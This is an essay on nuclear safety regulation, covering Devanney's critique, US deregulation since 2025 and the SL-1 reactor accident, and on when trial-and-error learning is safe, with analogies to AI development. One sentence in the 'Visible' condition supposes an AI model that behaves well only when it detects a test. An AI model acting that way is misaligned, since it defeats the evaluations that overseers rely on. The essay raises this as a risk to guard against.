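Devanney's *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* argues that Teller started from a false premise, which he calls the "Intolerable Harm Lie". He thinks another major release is certain to happen eventually, but that the harm its radiation does to the public will range from undetectable to far less than that of fossil fuels. If he is right, Teller's reason for ruling out trial and error no longer holds, and companies could have improved reactors through experience, including accidents, as aircraft makers did.

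Devanney's argument depends heavily on how the body responds to radiation. Regulators use the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to total dose, however slowly a person receives it. Devanney prefers the older idea that the body repairs the damage if the daily dose stays low enough. For someone who receives a small dose every day for a year, the first model adds up all 365 doses, while the second may predict no harm. The choice of model can therefore greatly change the estimated number of deaths from an accident.

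Devanney also accuses the industry of a "Negligible Probability Lie". A 1957 government report, WASH-740, put the chance of an accident with major public effects between one in 100,000 and one in a billion a year for each large reactor. Devanney objects that a tiny annual risk at one plant can become a near certainty across many plants over 50 years. Running 440 reactors for 50 years gives 22,000 reactor-years. At one in 100,000, the chance of at least one such accident over that period is about 20%, which is neither negligible nor close to certain. At the NRC's benchmark for core damage, the chance of at least one damaged core is 89%, though not every damaged core releases much radiation.

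Evidence from Fukushima gives some support to Devanney's argument. A United Nations scientific committee found no health effects among residents that it could attribute to radiation, while Japanese officials linked more than 2,000 deaths in the prefecture to the evacuation and other hardships after the disaster. But doses stayed low partly because people left and the wind carried much of the radioactive material out to sea. Chernobyl killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months and contributed to thousands of thyroid cancers among people exposed as children.

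Evidence on slow doses also counts against his view. Richardson and colleagues (2023) followed about 310,000 nuclear workers in the United States, Britain and France, and found that deaths from solid cancers rose with total dose, even though the workers received it gradually over years. That is hard to explain if the body repairs nearly all the damage from slow doses. Guerra and Khlaaf add that critics of the linear model have no well-tested replacement for it.

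Devanney compares nuclear accidents with the deaths caused by coal, which slow licensing helps to keep in use. That comparison is more convincing than any conclusion that accidents are an acceptable way to learn. Well over 100,000 people had to leave their homes around Fukushima, and they had not agreed to take part in a trial. A serious accident can also end the programme that was supposed to learn from it. Teller warned in 1953 that such an accident could be a "psychological disaster" for nuclear power, and Germany decided within months of Fukushima to close all its reactors.

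### A looser norm since 2025

President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power on 23 May 2025. In one, Order 14300, he told the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider its radiation limits. In another, he told the Department of Energy to speed up reactor testing.

The NRC made several of the resulting changes in late 2026. It now aims to finish most contested hearings in about a year and the simplest in six months, and it starts them while its staff are still reviewing the application (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026). The NRC says the standards for a licence have not changed. In November it announced that the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards would concentrate on new or safety-significant questions (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed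 Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). This saves effort on familiar designs, but someone must now judge which questions are significant before the committee's independent experts look at them.

In July the NRC also proposed dropping the rule that operators keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA), which is similar to the British duty. The maximum doses would not change. In ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026), NRC chairman Ho Nieh says the change removes ambiguity without lowering the standard, while Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists warns that parts of the proposal could allow higher doses in some cases. Dropping ALARA would weaken the norm even if the limits stay the same, because operators already below them would no longer have to ask whether they could reasonably do better.

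The Department of Energy has gone further. It traditionally authorized a small number of experimental reactors on government land, but its new pilot programme also covers commercial designs, some of them outside its laboratories. *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported that the department had rewritten its safety directives and shared them with the companies before the public could see them. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives* called this a "massive experiment" in deregulating untested reactors. The United States had run many experimental reactors before, including SL-1, where an accident killed the three operators in 1961.

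The US Department of Energy wanted at least three pilot reactors to reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026. *Criticality for fourth US microreactor to meet 4 July deadline* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reported that four did. *Oklo's Groves Becomes Fifth DOE Pilot Reactor to Reach Criticality* (Patel, 2026) reported a fifth in August, on private land in Texas. The fourth, built by Aalo Atomics, ran at "zero power", which is too little to heat the fuel much. Such a test checks the physics of the core but shows little about how the plant would cool itself after a failure at full power.

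Starting five reactors shows that the department can work quickly, but it is weak evidence that the new rules are safe enough. Even if each reactor had a 1 in 100 chance of a serious accident every year, all five would get through a year without one about 95% of the time. The department was also responsible for both meeting the president's deadline and deciding whether the reactors could start.

Companies can now use results from these reactors when they apply to the NRC for a commercial licence. They must still prove that they meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). This is a sensible way to combine trials with proof. An AI developer that relies on experience with an earlier model could do the same by listing how the new model differs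 and explaining why the old evidence still applies.

Guerra and Khlaaf argue that AI companies' demand for electricity is driving much of the deregulation. They warn that talk of an AI arms race distorts the weighing of costs and benefits, so the public accepts more radiation risk without a clear benefit. They also see a conflict of interest when AI companies invest in the nuclear firms that will supply them. ABC News also connects Trump's nuclear plans to rising demand from data centres, and Aalo designs its plants for them. But deregulation also has other causes. Congress had already ordered faster licensing in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, and critics like Devanney opposed the radiation rules for reasons unrelated to AI.

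Guerra and Khlaaf also doubt that new reactors can be ready in time. They report that AI companies want 5 to 50 extra gigawatts of nuclear power by 2028, although nuclear projects often take 10 to 20 years. Aalo went from breaking ground to a chain reaction in under eight months. But it plans to power a data centre in 2027 with a 10-megawatt reactor, and supplying 5 gigawatts would take 500 of those.

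## Early test reactors and the SL-1 accident

Teller wanted new reactors to be tested on paper, but the calculations needed data, and some of it came from wrecked reactors. In the 1950s, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ran small reactors in the Idaho desert to find out how they behaved when something went wrong, and its engineers deliberately blew one up. The first fatal accident at an American power reactor also happened there, in January 1961, at an Army plant called SL-1.

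### Breaking reactors on purpose

The AEC set up the National Reactor Testing Station in 1949 on and around a former naval gunnery range near the small town of Arco. The site grew to about 890 square miles, and engineers built 52 reactors on it. It relied mainly on distance to protect the public. In 1950 Teller's committee suggested that nobody live within R = 0.01√P miles of a reactor without a containment building, where P is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. The formula gives about half a mile for a 3,000-kilowatt reactor and 17 miles for a modern one producing 3 million kilowatts. A small reactor in the desert could therefore fail badly without endangering a town.

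At the time, many designers kept the water in a reactor under enough pressure to stop it boiling, because they expected steam bubbles to make the power unstable. Samuel Untermyer of Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, thought steam could make a reactor safer. Water slows neutrons, which makes them more likely to split uranium atoms, so steam that pushes water out of the core should weaken the chain reaction.

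Argonne built BORAX-I to test this idea. In the summers of 1953 and 1954, operators sat in a trailer half a mile away and pulled control rods, which absorb neutrons, out of the core by planned amounts while instruments recorded the power, temperature and pressure. Each time, the power shot up, steam formed, and the reactor shut itself down without damage. The team ran about 200 of these experiments, gradually making them more severe.

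On 22 July 1954, Argonne's engineers used a spring to fire the central control rod out of the core of BORAX-I. They expected the reactor to release about 80 megawatt-seconds of energy (a megawatt-second is a million joules), but it released 135. Most of the fuel melted, and the explosion burst the tank and threw the control-rod mechanism about 30 feet into the air. The only loss was a reactor that Argonne had already decided to sacrifice. The engineers now knew that boiling could stop a surge in power, and roughly how large a surge it could not stop. A year later another reactor in the series, BORAX-III, briefly supplied Arco with electricity.

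In 1955, an experiment accidentally caused a meltdown at the Experimental Breeder Reactor I (EBR-I), a liquid-metal-cooled reactor that had lit four bulbs with nuclear electricity in 1951. Its engineers had noticed that a rise in the fuel's temperature could increase the power, which would heat the fuel further. On 29 November, they cut off the coolant and raised the power to study this effect, intending to stop within seconds. The operator misunderstood the order to stop and moved the slow control rods instead of triggering the emergency shutdown. A colleague corrected the mistake about two seconds later, but nearly half the core melted.

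Nobody was hurt, and Argonne took the core apart to find the cause. The engineers concluded that the hot fuel rods had bent inwards, which strengthened the chain reaction. They built a new core with the rods braced against bending, and it ran stably. The EBR-I experiment had a clear question and a planned stopping point, but stopping depended on one person pressing the right button in time.

The Special Power Excursion Reactor Tests (SPERT) made this kind of work a regular program from 1955. An excursion is a sudden rise in power. The staff repeatedly produced excursions in small reactors, eventually four of them, while varying conditions such as the water temperature and the type of fuel. They wanted enough measurements to calculate how an accident would unfold in reactors that nobody would ever test to destruction.

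### A plant with known defects

SL-1 (Stationary Low-Power Reactor No. 1) was the prototype of a small power plant for remote military bases. It produced 3 megawatts of heat and about 200 kilowatts of electricity. Argonne designed it and started it up in August 1958, and a private contractor, Combustion Engineering, took over in February 1959. Soldiers and other servicemen ran the shifts. The Atomic Energy Commission's *SL-1 Accident* (1961), the report of its Investigation Board, says one purpose of the reactor was to gain experience running such a plant with only military personnel.

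The plant had to be easy to transport, so Argonne kept the core small. The structure had room for 59 fuel assemblies and nine control rods, but 40 assemblies and five rods were enough. *Some Aspects of the WTR and SL-1 Accidents* (Tardiff, 1962), a paper from the AEC's reactor division, explains that this gave the central rod unusually strong control over the reactor. Lifting that rod could make the reactor critical even with the other four fully inserted.

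A new core contains extra fuel to last for several years, and designers often add boron to absorb the surplus neutrons until the fuel burns down. Argonne had planned to mix the boron into SL-1's fuel, but this proved difficult. To save time, it instead had thin strips of boron and aluminium welded to the sides of the fuel assemblies. In 1959, inspectors saw that the strips were bowing between the welds, and in August 1960 they found that large pieces were missing. The strips had also wedged the central assemblies so tightly that workers struggled to pull them out by hand, and more material fell off when they did.

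The missing boron reduced the shutdown margin, which is how far below criticality a reactor stays when all its control rods are in, expressed as a percentage of reactivity. Combustion Engineering estimated that the core had gained about 2 percentage points more reactivity than expected. The boron had originally offset about 11 points, so roughly 18% of it seemed to be missing. Tardiff reports that operators had to lift the central rod 19.2 inches to make the reactor critical early in the core's life, but only 16.1 inches by February 1960 and 14.3 by September.

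In November 1960 the operators inserted strips of cadmium, another neutron absorber, which recovered about one percentage point. But a formal report on the boron loss had recommended continuing to run the reactor and ending the routine fuel inspections, because each inspection risked knocking off more boron. A core that fragile still needed watching, and the safer way to avoid damaging it was to shut the reactor down until someone had replaced the boron strips. The Atomic Energy Commission's Board thought that further inspections might have produced evidence that changed the decision to keep operating.

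The control rods were also becoming less reliable. In an emergency, the operators would release the rods, which were supposed to fall into the core under their own weight. According to Tardiff, the logs recorded about 4,300 rod movements, and a rod performed unsatisfactorily in 84 of them, or 2%. In 46 cases a rod did not fall freely during a rapid shutdown, and the motor had to help it or drive it in. The plant had been running for more than two years, but 33 cases of sluggish or sticking rods occurred in the last two months of 1960 alone.

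At least twice, crews used a pipe wrench to move a rod that the motor could not. On 20 December the plant superintendent ordered every shift to run the rods through their full travel to keep them moving, but he suspended the exercise two days later for a special power run. When the operators dropped the five rods on 23 December to shut the reactor down, two fell cleanly in about 0.8 seconds, one fell half an inch and stuck, and two did not move.

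If each rod had stuck independently 2% of the time, three or more of the five would have stuck together in only about one test in 13,000. The 2% is an average over all kinds of movement, so the true rate for drops may have been higher, but the result still suggests that something was affecting several rods at once. Some witnesses blamed dirt in the seals around the drive shafts, while others thought the bowed boron strips were squeezing the channels in which the rods moved. The Atomic Energy Commission's Board suggested that sticking seals were such an old and familiar problem that staff might not have recognised a new one.

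Little of this reached the people who could have stopped the reactor. Combustion Engineering had filed 38 malfunction reports by mid-December, most of them about leaks, fans, circuit breakers and instruments. Very few concerned sticking rods, and the AEC was not told that the rods were sticking more often. The company's own project manager told the Board that they had been unaware of any significant difficulty with the rods. AEC headquarters did know about the boron loss, but the reports it received did not describe it as serious.

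In the second half of 1960, the AEC's Idaho office rejected a proposal to run SL-1 at 8.5 megawatts because of the radiation levels this would cause in routine operation. But it let the power rise to 4.7 megawatts, 57% above the original limit, because it did not consider this a significant change. A significant change would have required a new review by the AEC's licensing staff, who had asked in 1958 for a new hazards report before any operation at higher power. The officials who wanted to proceed therefore also decided whether there would be an independent review. An AI company is in the same position when it decides for itself whether a new version of a model differs enough from the last to need a full safety evaluation.

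There were many other inspections, but Tardiff says most of the formal ones dealt with radiation protection and industrial safety, and that the teams included no nuclear or reactor engineers. Only two independent reviews had covered the safety of the whole plant, one before it started up and the other when Combustion Engineering took over.

### The night of 3 January 1961

When a uranium atom splits, most of the neutrons come out almost instantly, but about 0.7% emerge seconds or up to a minute later. A reactor in normal operation needs these delayed neutrons to keep its chain reaction going, so its power changes slowly enough to control. If reactivity rises more than about 0.7% above criticality, the instant, or prompt, neutrons can sustain the reaction alone, a condition engineers call prompt criticality.

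The Atomic Energy Commission's Board calculated that the SL-1 explosion required reactivity to rise about 1 to 2% beyond ordinary criticality, at 2 to 4% a second. Subtracting the 0.7% due to delayed neutrons from the 2% leaves 1.3%. If each generation of neutrons lasts 60 millionths of a second, a reasonable round number for a small water-cooled core, the formula τ = ℓ/k from the 1955 Geneva paper implies that power would grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 0.0046 seconds, or a thousandfold in about 0.03 seconds.

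SL-1 had been shut down for maintenance since 23 December. Workers had taken the control-rod drives apart to insert 44 wires for measuring neutrons inside the core. On the evening of 3 January, three servicemen (a shift supervisor, an operator and a trainee) were reassembling the drives. The job included lifting each rod a few inches by hand while attaching or removing a clamp. The written procedure limited the lift to four inches but gave no reason, although Tardiff says the training covered the danger and the operators understood it. Nothing physically prevented a person from lifting the rod further. All three men were in the reactor room, so nobody was watching the instruments in the control room, and most of the instruments' recorders were switched off, both of which the plant's procedures allowed.

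The alarm reached the station's firefighters at 9:01 p.m. Two of the men had died instantly, and the third died about two hours later. Radiation in the reactor room was between 500 and 1,000 roentgens an hour, enough to give a rescuer a fatal dose within an hour or so. The first responders had to work in short visits, and 22 of them received between 3 and 27 roentgens. Little radioactive material escaped, even though the building had not been designed to contain it. An AEC official estimated that a person standing outdoors at the downwind boundary would have received less than 100 millirem from the passing cloud, compared with the 500 millirem then permitted in a year.

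In May 1961, the Board used the results of BORAX and SPERT to estimate that the central rod had to rise at least 16 inches to make the reactor critical. To cause the explosion, it then had to rise another 6 to 8 inches at around 24 inches a second, which would take about a third of a second. When engineers took the wreckage apart, they found the rod jammed at 20 inches. According to General Electric's *Final Report of SL-1 Recovery Operation* (1962), the excursion released 130 megawatt-seconds. Steam threw the water above the core against the lid at pressures up to 10,000 pounds per square inch, and the reactor vessel jumped about nine feet.

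### What the investigators could not establish

The Atomic Energy Commission's Board never found out why the rod rose so far. It thought the least implausible explanation was that the rod had stuck and then come free while one or more of the men were pulling hard. The evidence for this is thin. Witnesses said that the central rod had never given trouble, and it was one of the two that fell cleanly on 23 December. The Board did note at least one recent occasion when it did not fall cleanly. The Idaho National Laboratory, the testing station's successor, says in a short account that the central rod "had a history of sticking", which is a stronger claim than the testimony supports.

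In April 1962, after examining new evidence from the core, the Board said it still did not know why the rod had moved. General Electric found that a person could have lifted the rod fast enough, and that no other way of moving it fitted the evidence. These findings did not show whether the lift was accidental, misjudged or deliberate.

The Board also warned that neither the missing boron nor the sticking rods was necessarily related directly to the accident. But the loss of boron probably affected how severe it was, whatever the reason the rod was lifted. By 1962 investigators thought the reactor had become critical with the rod between 14 and 16 inches out, so at 20 inches the rod was 4 to 6 inches past that point. Early in the core's life, the same lift would have taken it less than an inch past. A core with its boron intact might still have been destroyed, because the explosion jammed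 the rod at 20 inches and it might otherwise have kept rising, but the larger margin would at least have required a longer pull.

The Board concluded that, whatever the cause of the accident, the core and the control system had deteriorated so much beforehand that a prudent operator would not have kept running the reactor without a thorough review. Combustion Engineering, the Idaho office and several parts of AEC headquarters shared responsibility for this. The Board found no evidence that the three men had done anything other than the prescribed work, which crews had carried out many times before without incident.

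### The response

*The Aftermath*, a chapter in Idaho National Laboratory's history of the site, describes how the AEC responded to the accident. Commissioner Robert Wilson told Congress that future designs would not let the movement of a single control rod make a reactor critical. The AEC surveyed all 47 licensed reactors in the country about their shutdown procedures and control equipment, and restricted how some of them could operate. It told the managers of its own reactors to check their shutdown margins and to allow operation and maintenance only under fully qualified supervisors.

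The AEC also ordered operators of its small experimental reactors to write out all their procedures in detail. Joe Hensheid, who supervised one of these reactors, recalled that two-page documents grew into thick books. Some reactors at the site stood idle for two years while committees reviewed them, and they produced no new knowledge in that time. Hensheid said that the years of meetings without experiments "were hard on everyone". But much of what would have prevented the SL-1 accident, such as a mechanical stop to keep the rod from rising too far, would have disrupted research far less.

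The accident also increased support for deliberate experiments. According to the Idaho National Laboratory history, the AEC's safety advisers strongly backed SPERT because they wanted to understand destructive excursions before companies built much larger reactors. In November 1962 the SPERT staff destroyed a core with metal-plate fuel like SL-1's. Slightly milder tests had melted some fuel without producing much pressure. This one released only about 31 megawatt-seconds, less than a quarter of the energy of BORAX-I, but a burst of steam wrecked the core a few thousandths of a second after power peaked. The staff had found the threshold for this destruction by making their tests more severe in small steps. They could risk crossing it because the reactor was expendable and nobody was near.

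### An experiment and a routine

BORAX-I and SL-1 were small water-cooled reactors at the same testing station, and they released almost the same amount of energy after their central control rods were withdrawn. The BORAX team had recorded their prediction, so they could measure its error. They had also set a minimum distance for people and planned the test as the reactor's last. At SL-1, three men were standing on top of the reactor because everyone regarded the work as maintenance.

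The Army also ran SL-1 to learn how military crews managed the plant, how quickly the fuel burned and which components needed improvement. But nobody had decided how much boron loss, or how frequent rod sticking, would require ending the trial, so the crew managed each new defect while the reactor kept running. A company that studies an AI model by letting only its own staff use it can still make the same mistake unless it decides beforehand which observations would make it withdraw access.

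SL-1 had one clear stopping rule. The reactor was not supposed to start unless each control rod fell into place within a set time. Witnesses told the Atomic Energy Commission's Board that when a rod failed this test, the operators repeated it. A rod that sticks half the time has an 87.5% chance of passing at least once in three attempts, so a pass obtained by repeating the test is weak evidence that the rod will fall in an emergency. An AI safety evaluation is weak evidence for the same reason if the developer reruns it after a failure and counts only the pass.

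## When trial and error is a safe way to learn

Engineers learned from blowing up the BORAX-I reactor in a planned test whose damage they could accept, but the accident that killed the SL-1 reactor's crew was not a planned test. Since the 1970s, political scientists and organizational researchers have argued about when people can safely learn to run a hazardous technology by using it.

### The case against trial without error

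Wildavsky's *Trial Without Error* (1979) is a letter to *American Scientist*, dated four days after the Three Mile Island accident began. In it, he denied that the accident had refuted his earlier article, which argued that avoiding all risk is the most dangerous policy. He objected to the rule that nobody may try something new without a guarantee against error. He wrote that people learn by discovering they were wrong, and that the steam engine would never have survived such a rule.

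He expected the rule to make society less safe as well as poorer. First models are rarely reliable, and engineers improve the next ones by seeing what failed. An operator who must prove that no harm will occur has to rule out one hypothetical accident after another, which small organizations can seldom afford. Fewer designs then remain in use, so an unforeseen fault in one affects more people, and society has already spent the money it would need to respond. He also warned that people can end up replacing a banned chemical of slight, familiar toxicity with one they know much less about.

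His example of the steam engine supports him only in part. Engineers did learn to build safer boilers, and no single explosion could kill more than the people on or near one boat. But they learned from accidents that killed passengers. Boilers on American steamboats exploded for more than three decades, killing more than 2,000 people, before Congress passed an effective law in 1852 that required regular inspections and pressure tests.

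Wildavsky did not want to leave everything to resilience, because too many surprises at once would overwhelm people's ability to respond. He favored guarding in advance against the most likely or most dangerous evils and dealing with the rest as they occurred. In *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978), Wildavsky and Weiner described an extreme case in which the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe. In that case, people have to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover.

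But anticipation works only against dangers that people understand. A town can build a flood wall if it knows how high its river rises. When a danger is both poorly understood and impossible to recover from, resilience may fail because too little survives to rebuild with, and anticipation may fail because nobody knows what to guard against. Many people who worry about advanced AI think it is this kind of danger.

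One response is to assume the worst. Wildavsky objected that this counts severity twice, because a risk assessment already weighs each outcome by how bad it is. An analyst who multiplies a 1% chance by a loss of $1 billion gets an expected loss of $10 million, and has no reason to raise that figure just because the possible loss is large. The objection is fair if the 1% rests on good evidence. But if the analyst thinks 0.01%, 1% and 10% are equally likely to be the right figure, their average is about 3.7%, so uncertainty about the probability justifies some of the extra caution.

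To guard against surprises, Wildavsky wanted the country to use several sources of energy, and he said he would limit nuclear power if it were about to dominate the others. This part of his argument poses a problem for AI, because a few companies make the most capable models and many products run on each of them. A hidden fault in one model could appear at once in every product that runs on it.

### Small errors on a flight deck

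High-reliability researchers studied organizations that had to prevent their worst errors without first learning from them. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) reports observations from American aircraft carriers. Crews, many of them about 20 years old, launched and landed jets on a short, moving runway surrounded by fuel and live bombs. Almost the whole crew changed about every 40 months.

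A jet landing on an aircraft carrier catches a cable with its tailhook, and machinery below deck absorbs the pull. Before each landing, operators set four of these machines by hand for the aircraft's weight and speed. If they set one for too heavy an aircraft, it can tear the tailhook out, and if they set it for too light an aircraft, the jet can roll off the end of the deck. As many as a dozen people around the ship may be listening as the operators confirm the settings, and any of them can point out a wrong one. By April 1987 the USS *Enterprise* had made 250,000 landings, which took about a million settings, with no recorded case of an aircraft being lost because of a wrong setting. Experienced crew members estimated that the entire fleet had made six or seven serious setting errors in 20 years.

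Crews reach this standard by practising under easier conditions. After a refit, they spend many weeks handling individual aircraft, then many more handling gradually larger groups. They also plan movements on a model of the deck. One researcher who tried the model parked the aircraft so badly that a real crew would have had to push one overboard to free the others. On one carrier, the Navy cut this preparation by two weeks to save money. The crew had to finish training during a difficult exercise in mid-ocean, and the researchers saw the risks to people and equipment increase.

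Flights are also easy to stop. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the deck must suspend them if they see certain dangers, without asking a superior first. Officers may criticize the decision later, but they do not punish a sailor for being wrong. Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini (1991) described a similar practice among air traffic controllers, who gather behind a colleague with a crowded screen and point out possible conflicts between aircraft.

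Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later turned such observations into five principles, which the online essay *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* quotes from a summary of their book *Managing the Unexpected*. Reliable organizations pay close attention to failures, distrust simple explanations, monitor daily operations, keep resources ready for recovery, and let the people who know most decide in a crisis. They treat a near miss as a sign that something is wrong with the system. The essay also cites a hospital that adopted such methods and reported that serious safety events fell to zero over nine years. Its author was unsure how much to believe this, partly because the hospital counted only departures from a "standard of care", which is vague.

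Carrier crews still learned a lot by trial and error. When the Navy introduced jets and angled decks after 1946, crews had to work out new procedures at sea, and the written rules came to record past mistakes. Rochlin and colleagues expected the Soviet Navy, which had no experience with large carriers, to lose some lives while learning to operate one.

The Navy's records of small errors were also incomplete. Nobody documented a wrong cable setting if someone corrected it in time, because the Navy did not require a report. The crew could learn from the correction immediately, but an analyst could not tell whether such corrections were becoming more common.

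High-reliability methods may also depend on doing much the same thing many times. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), who criticize high-reliability theory, list stable technical processes among the features of these organizations. An AI developer may replace its best model within months, so it has less chance to repeat the same work than a flight crew that lands the same types of jet thousands of times. *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* notes that a carrier crew or an air traffic controller gets much faster and clearer feedback than an AI researcher does, and suggests that designing new aircraft would be a closer comparison.

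### Protection first, then trials

In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) doubted that many industries could copy air traffic control, where people have nearly complete information and there are few ways to go wrong. They studied American policy on toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering, the ozone layer and climate change. They thought errors were inevitable in all these fields and that some could be catastrophic. They recommended protecting against the worst outcome first, leaning towards caution where knowledge was poor, and then learning from tests and experience with those protections in place.

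Research on recombinant DNA, in which scientists splice genetic material from one organism into another, came closest to this ideal. In the mid-1970s, people feared that altered bacteria might escape from a laboratory and start an epidemic. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) prohibited six classes of experiment and required containment for the rest, using both physical barriers and organisms that were unlikely to establish themselves outside. Researchers then tested worst-case scenarios, concentrating on the strain of *E. coli* that most experiments used. As the tests and thousands of ordinary experiments revealed no harm, the NIH relaxed the rules in stages, eventually dropping all the prohibitions and most of the containment requirements.

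American reactors had similar protection at first, but they grew too large for regulators to rely on it. In the early 1960s, the largest one in operation produced 200 megawatts of electricity, and regulators relied on the containment building to withstand the worst accident they considered credible. In 1966, companies ordered 21 reactors about six times as powerful. Nobody could guarantee that a building would hold the molten core of a reactor that size. In 1967 the Atomic Energy Commission therefore put more emphasis on preventing meltdowns, which required regulators to foresee every sequence of failures that might cause one.

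The plant's designers did not foresee the sequence of failures at Three Mile Island. But the containment building trapped most of the radioactive material that escaped from the damaged fuel, and regulators then used the accident to improve operator training, control panels and emergency procedures. This supports Wildavsky's claim that use reveals dangers that analysis misses. It also supports Teller's insistence on preparing for accidents, because without the building the same accident could have done far more harm.

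Morone and Woodhouse held that ordinary trial and error requires that the effects of an error be bearable and that people get clear feedback fairly soon. If a problem does not meet both conditions, they advised changing the problem before trials begin. Containment can make an error bearable. When feedback is slow, people can try several approaches at once, as the Manhattan Project did with methods of enriching uranium. When other causes could explain a result, a pilot programme can control for some of them.

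Judging the feedback is harder than this advice suggests. In May 1985, British scientists reported that the ozone above Antarctica was thinning severely every spring, which the atmospheric models of the time had not predicted. Morone and Woodhouse later wrote that damage to the ozone layer might turn out to be somewhat less than scientists had first expected.

### When a mistake becomes hard to correct

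Even clear feedback does little good if it comes too late to act on. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but know too little about the harm it will do. By the time they know enough, changing it is slow and expensive. Croy (1996) repeats Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 manufacturers could easily have changed the car's design, but nobody could foresee the air pollution it would cause. The pollution is now obvious, but much of the economy depends on cars.

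*Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that the groups that benefit from a technology can also resist changing it. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) describes several other obstacles to correction that Collingridge identified. Competitors may all try to perfect the same design and neglect the alternatives. Experts may protect their favourite technology from criticism, or a few of them may dominate a field. In the 1930s, for example, the leading authority's findings on environmental lead determined a safe exposure limit that turned out to be wrong. Large projects are especially hard to correct because they take a long time to build, cost a great deal before they produce anything, and need specialized infrastructure.

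AI is easier to correct in some respects than in others. A company can replace a model on its own servers overnight, but it cannot easily reverse years of investment in data centres. Customers who have reorganized their work around the model may also object if the company withdraws it.

Collingridge advised people to choose technologies whose mistakes they could discover and correct quickly and cheaply. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some forecast of the mistakes. If people in 1908 could not predict air pollution from cars, they could not have budgeted to monitor it either. He recommends keeping some easily corrected options open without requiring every technology to be easy to correct. His objection is a good argument against spending heavily to correct trivial faults. But a developer needs only a rough judgement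 that one of a system's errors could be severe, not a precise forecast, to justify a reliable way of shutting it down.

An organization that has recovered from every failure so far can still be close to the limit of what it can handle. This risk is a central concern of resilience engineering, a field that Erik Hollnagel and David Woods helped to found. Hollnagel lists four abilities that an organization needs: responding to events, monitoring its situation, learning from experience and anticipating what may happen. Woods writes in *Resilience and the Ability to Anticipate* that people must also keep checking whether their present capacity to adapt will meet future demands. If they miss signs that this capacity is shrinking, the system can collapse suddenly.

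Suppose a safety team can investigate an average of ten incidents a week. In a standard model of queues, where incidents arrive at random, an incident takes an average of 1/(10 − λ) weeks from report to conclusion, where λ is the average number arriving each week. At five incidents a week, this takes about a day and a half. At nine it takes a week, and at nine and a half it takes two. Above ten, the backlog grows without limit. If incidents became more frequent each month, the number solved would also rise until the team reached its limit, so a manager who counted only solved cases would miss the growing delays. Wildavsky described anticipation and resilience as competing for the same resources, but a resilient team in Woods's sense also has to anticipate when its own capacity will run out, even if it cannot predict the next incident.

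### Five conditions

Taken together, these arguments suggest that trial and error is a safe way to learn when errors are small, visible, quickly reported, correctable, and informative about the next step. A simple calculation shows how the conditions depend on one another. Suppose a fault does harm worth c a day until someone corrects it. The cost of learning about it is

L = c × (t₁ + t₂ + t₃)

where t₁ is the time before anyone notices the harm, t₂ is the time before the news reaches someone who can act, and t₃ is the time needed to correct the fault. Let B be the later harm that the lesson could prevent, and q the chance that it will apply to the next system. The trial is worthwhile only if L is less than q × B.

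If the fault costs $3,000 a day, and people take ten days to notice it, two to report it and three to correct it, L is $45,000. A lesson with a 50% chance of preventing $1 million of later harm is worth $500,000, so the trial pays for itself. A large enough change in any one of these numbers would reverse the result.

**The possible harm must be small.** The worst error the trial could plausibly cause has to be bearable, including for people who gain nothing from the trial. If a fault can cause a loss of $10 billion on its first day, reporting it promptly will not make that loss bearable. A record of only minor errors does not show that the trial is safe, unless something prevents a major one.

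**Visible.** Morone and Woodhouse report that persuasive evidence of the pesticide DDT's harm took about 25 years to accumulate. In the example, a fault that went unnoticed for that long would cost about $27 million. Problems with AI would be similarly hard to notice if a model behaved well only when it detected a test, or if misuse left no trace in the developer's logs.

For trial and error to be safe, faults must be reported quickly to the people who can stop the system. Until those people know about a fault, the harm continues just as if nobody had noticed it. Operators of the SL-1 reactor could see that the control rods were sticking more often, but nobody told the Atomic Energy Commission.

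**Correctable.** A developer might discover a dangerous ability in an open-weight model within a day and announce it within an hour, but could not recall the copies, so t₃ in the formula would have no upper limit. The developer may learn how to make the next model safer while this one continues to cause harm.

**The trial must be informative about the next step.** Operating a 200-megawatt reactor safely did not show that containment would work for one six times as powerful. If q is close to zero, even a small trial is a waste, and it can do harm if people treat its success as permission to take a step it did not test. OpenAI's continuity assumption amounts to a claim that q is high from one model to the next.

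Developers can sometimes meet a missing condition by changing the trial, as Morone and Woodhouse proposed, but this may weaken another condition. Confining a model more tightly is likely to make its errors smaller, but developers then learn less about how it would behave with real users and tools. Carrier crews handle a similar problem by adding aircraft gradually, so that each stage of practice closely resembles the next. They know that a more crowded deck is harder to manage, whereas AI developers may not know which small step will suddenly make errors much more serious.

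## How much safety a trial period can prove

People who run a hazardous system for a while without a disaster learn that disasters are not very common. Statisticians can calculate how high the disaster rate could still be, and it is often higher than people expect.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same chance p of failing each time someone uses it, and one use has no effect on the next. The chance of n uses in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean record becomes less likely as p grows, so a statistician can look for the value of p at which it would have only a 5% chance:

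(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

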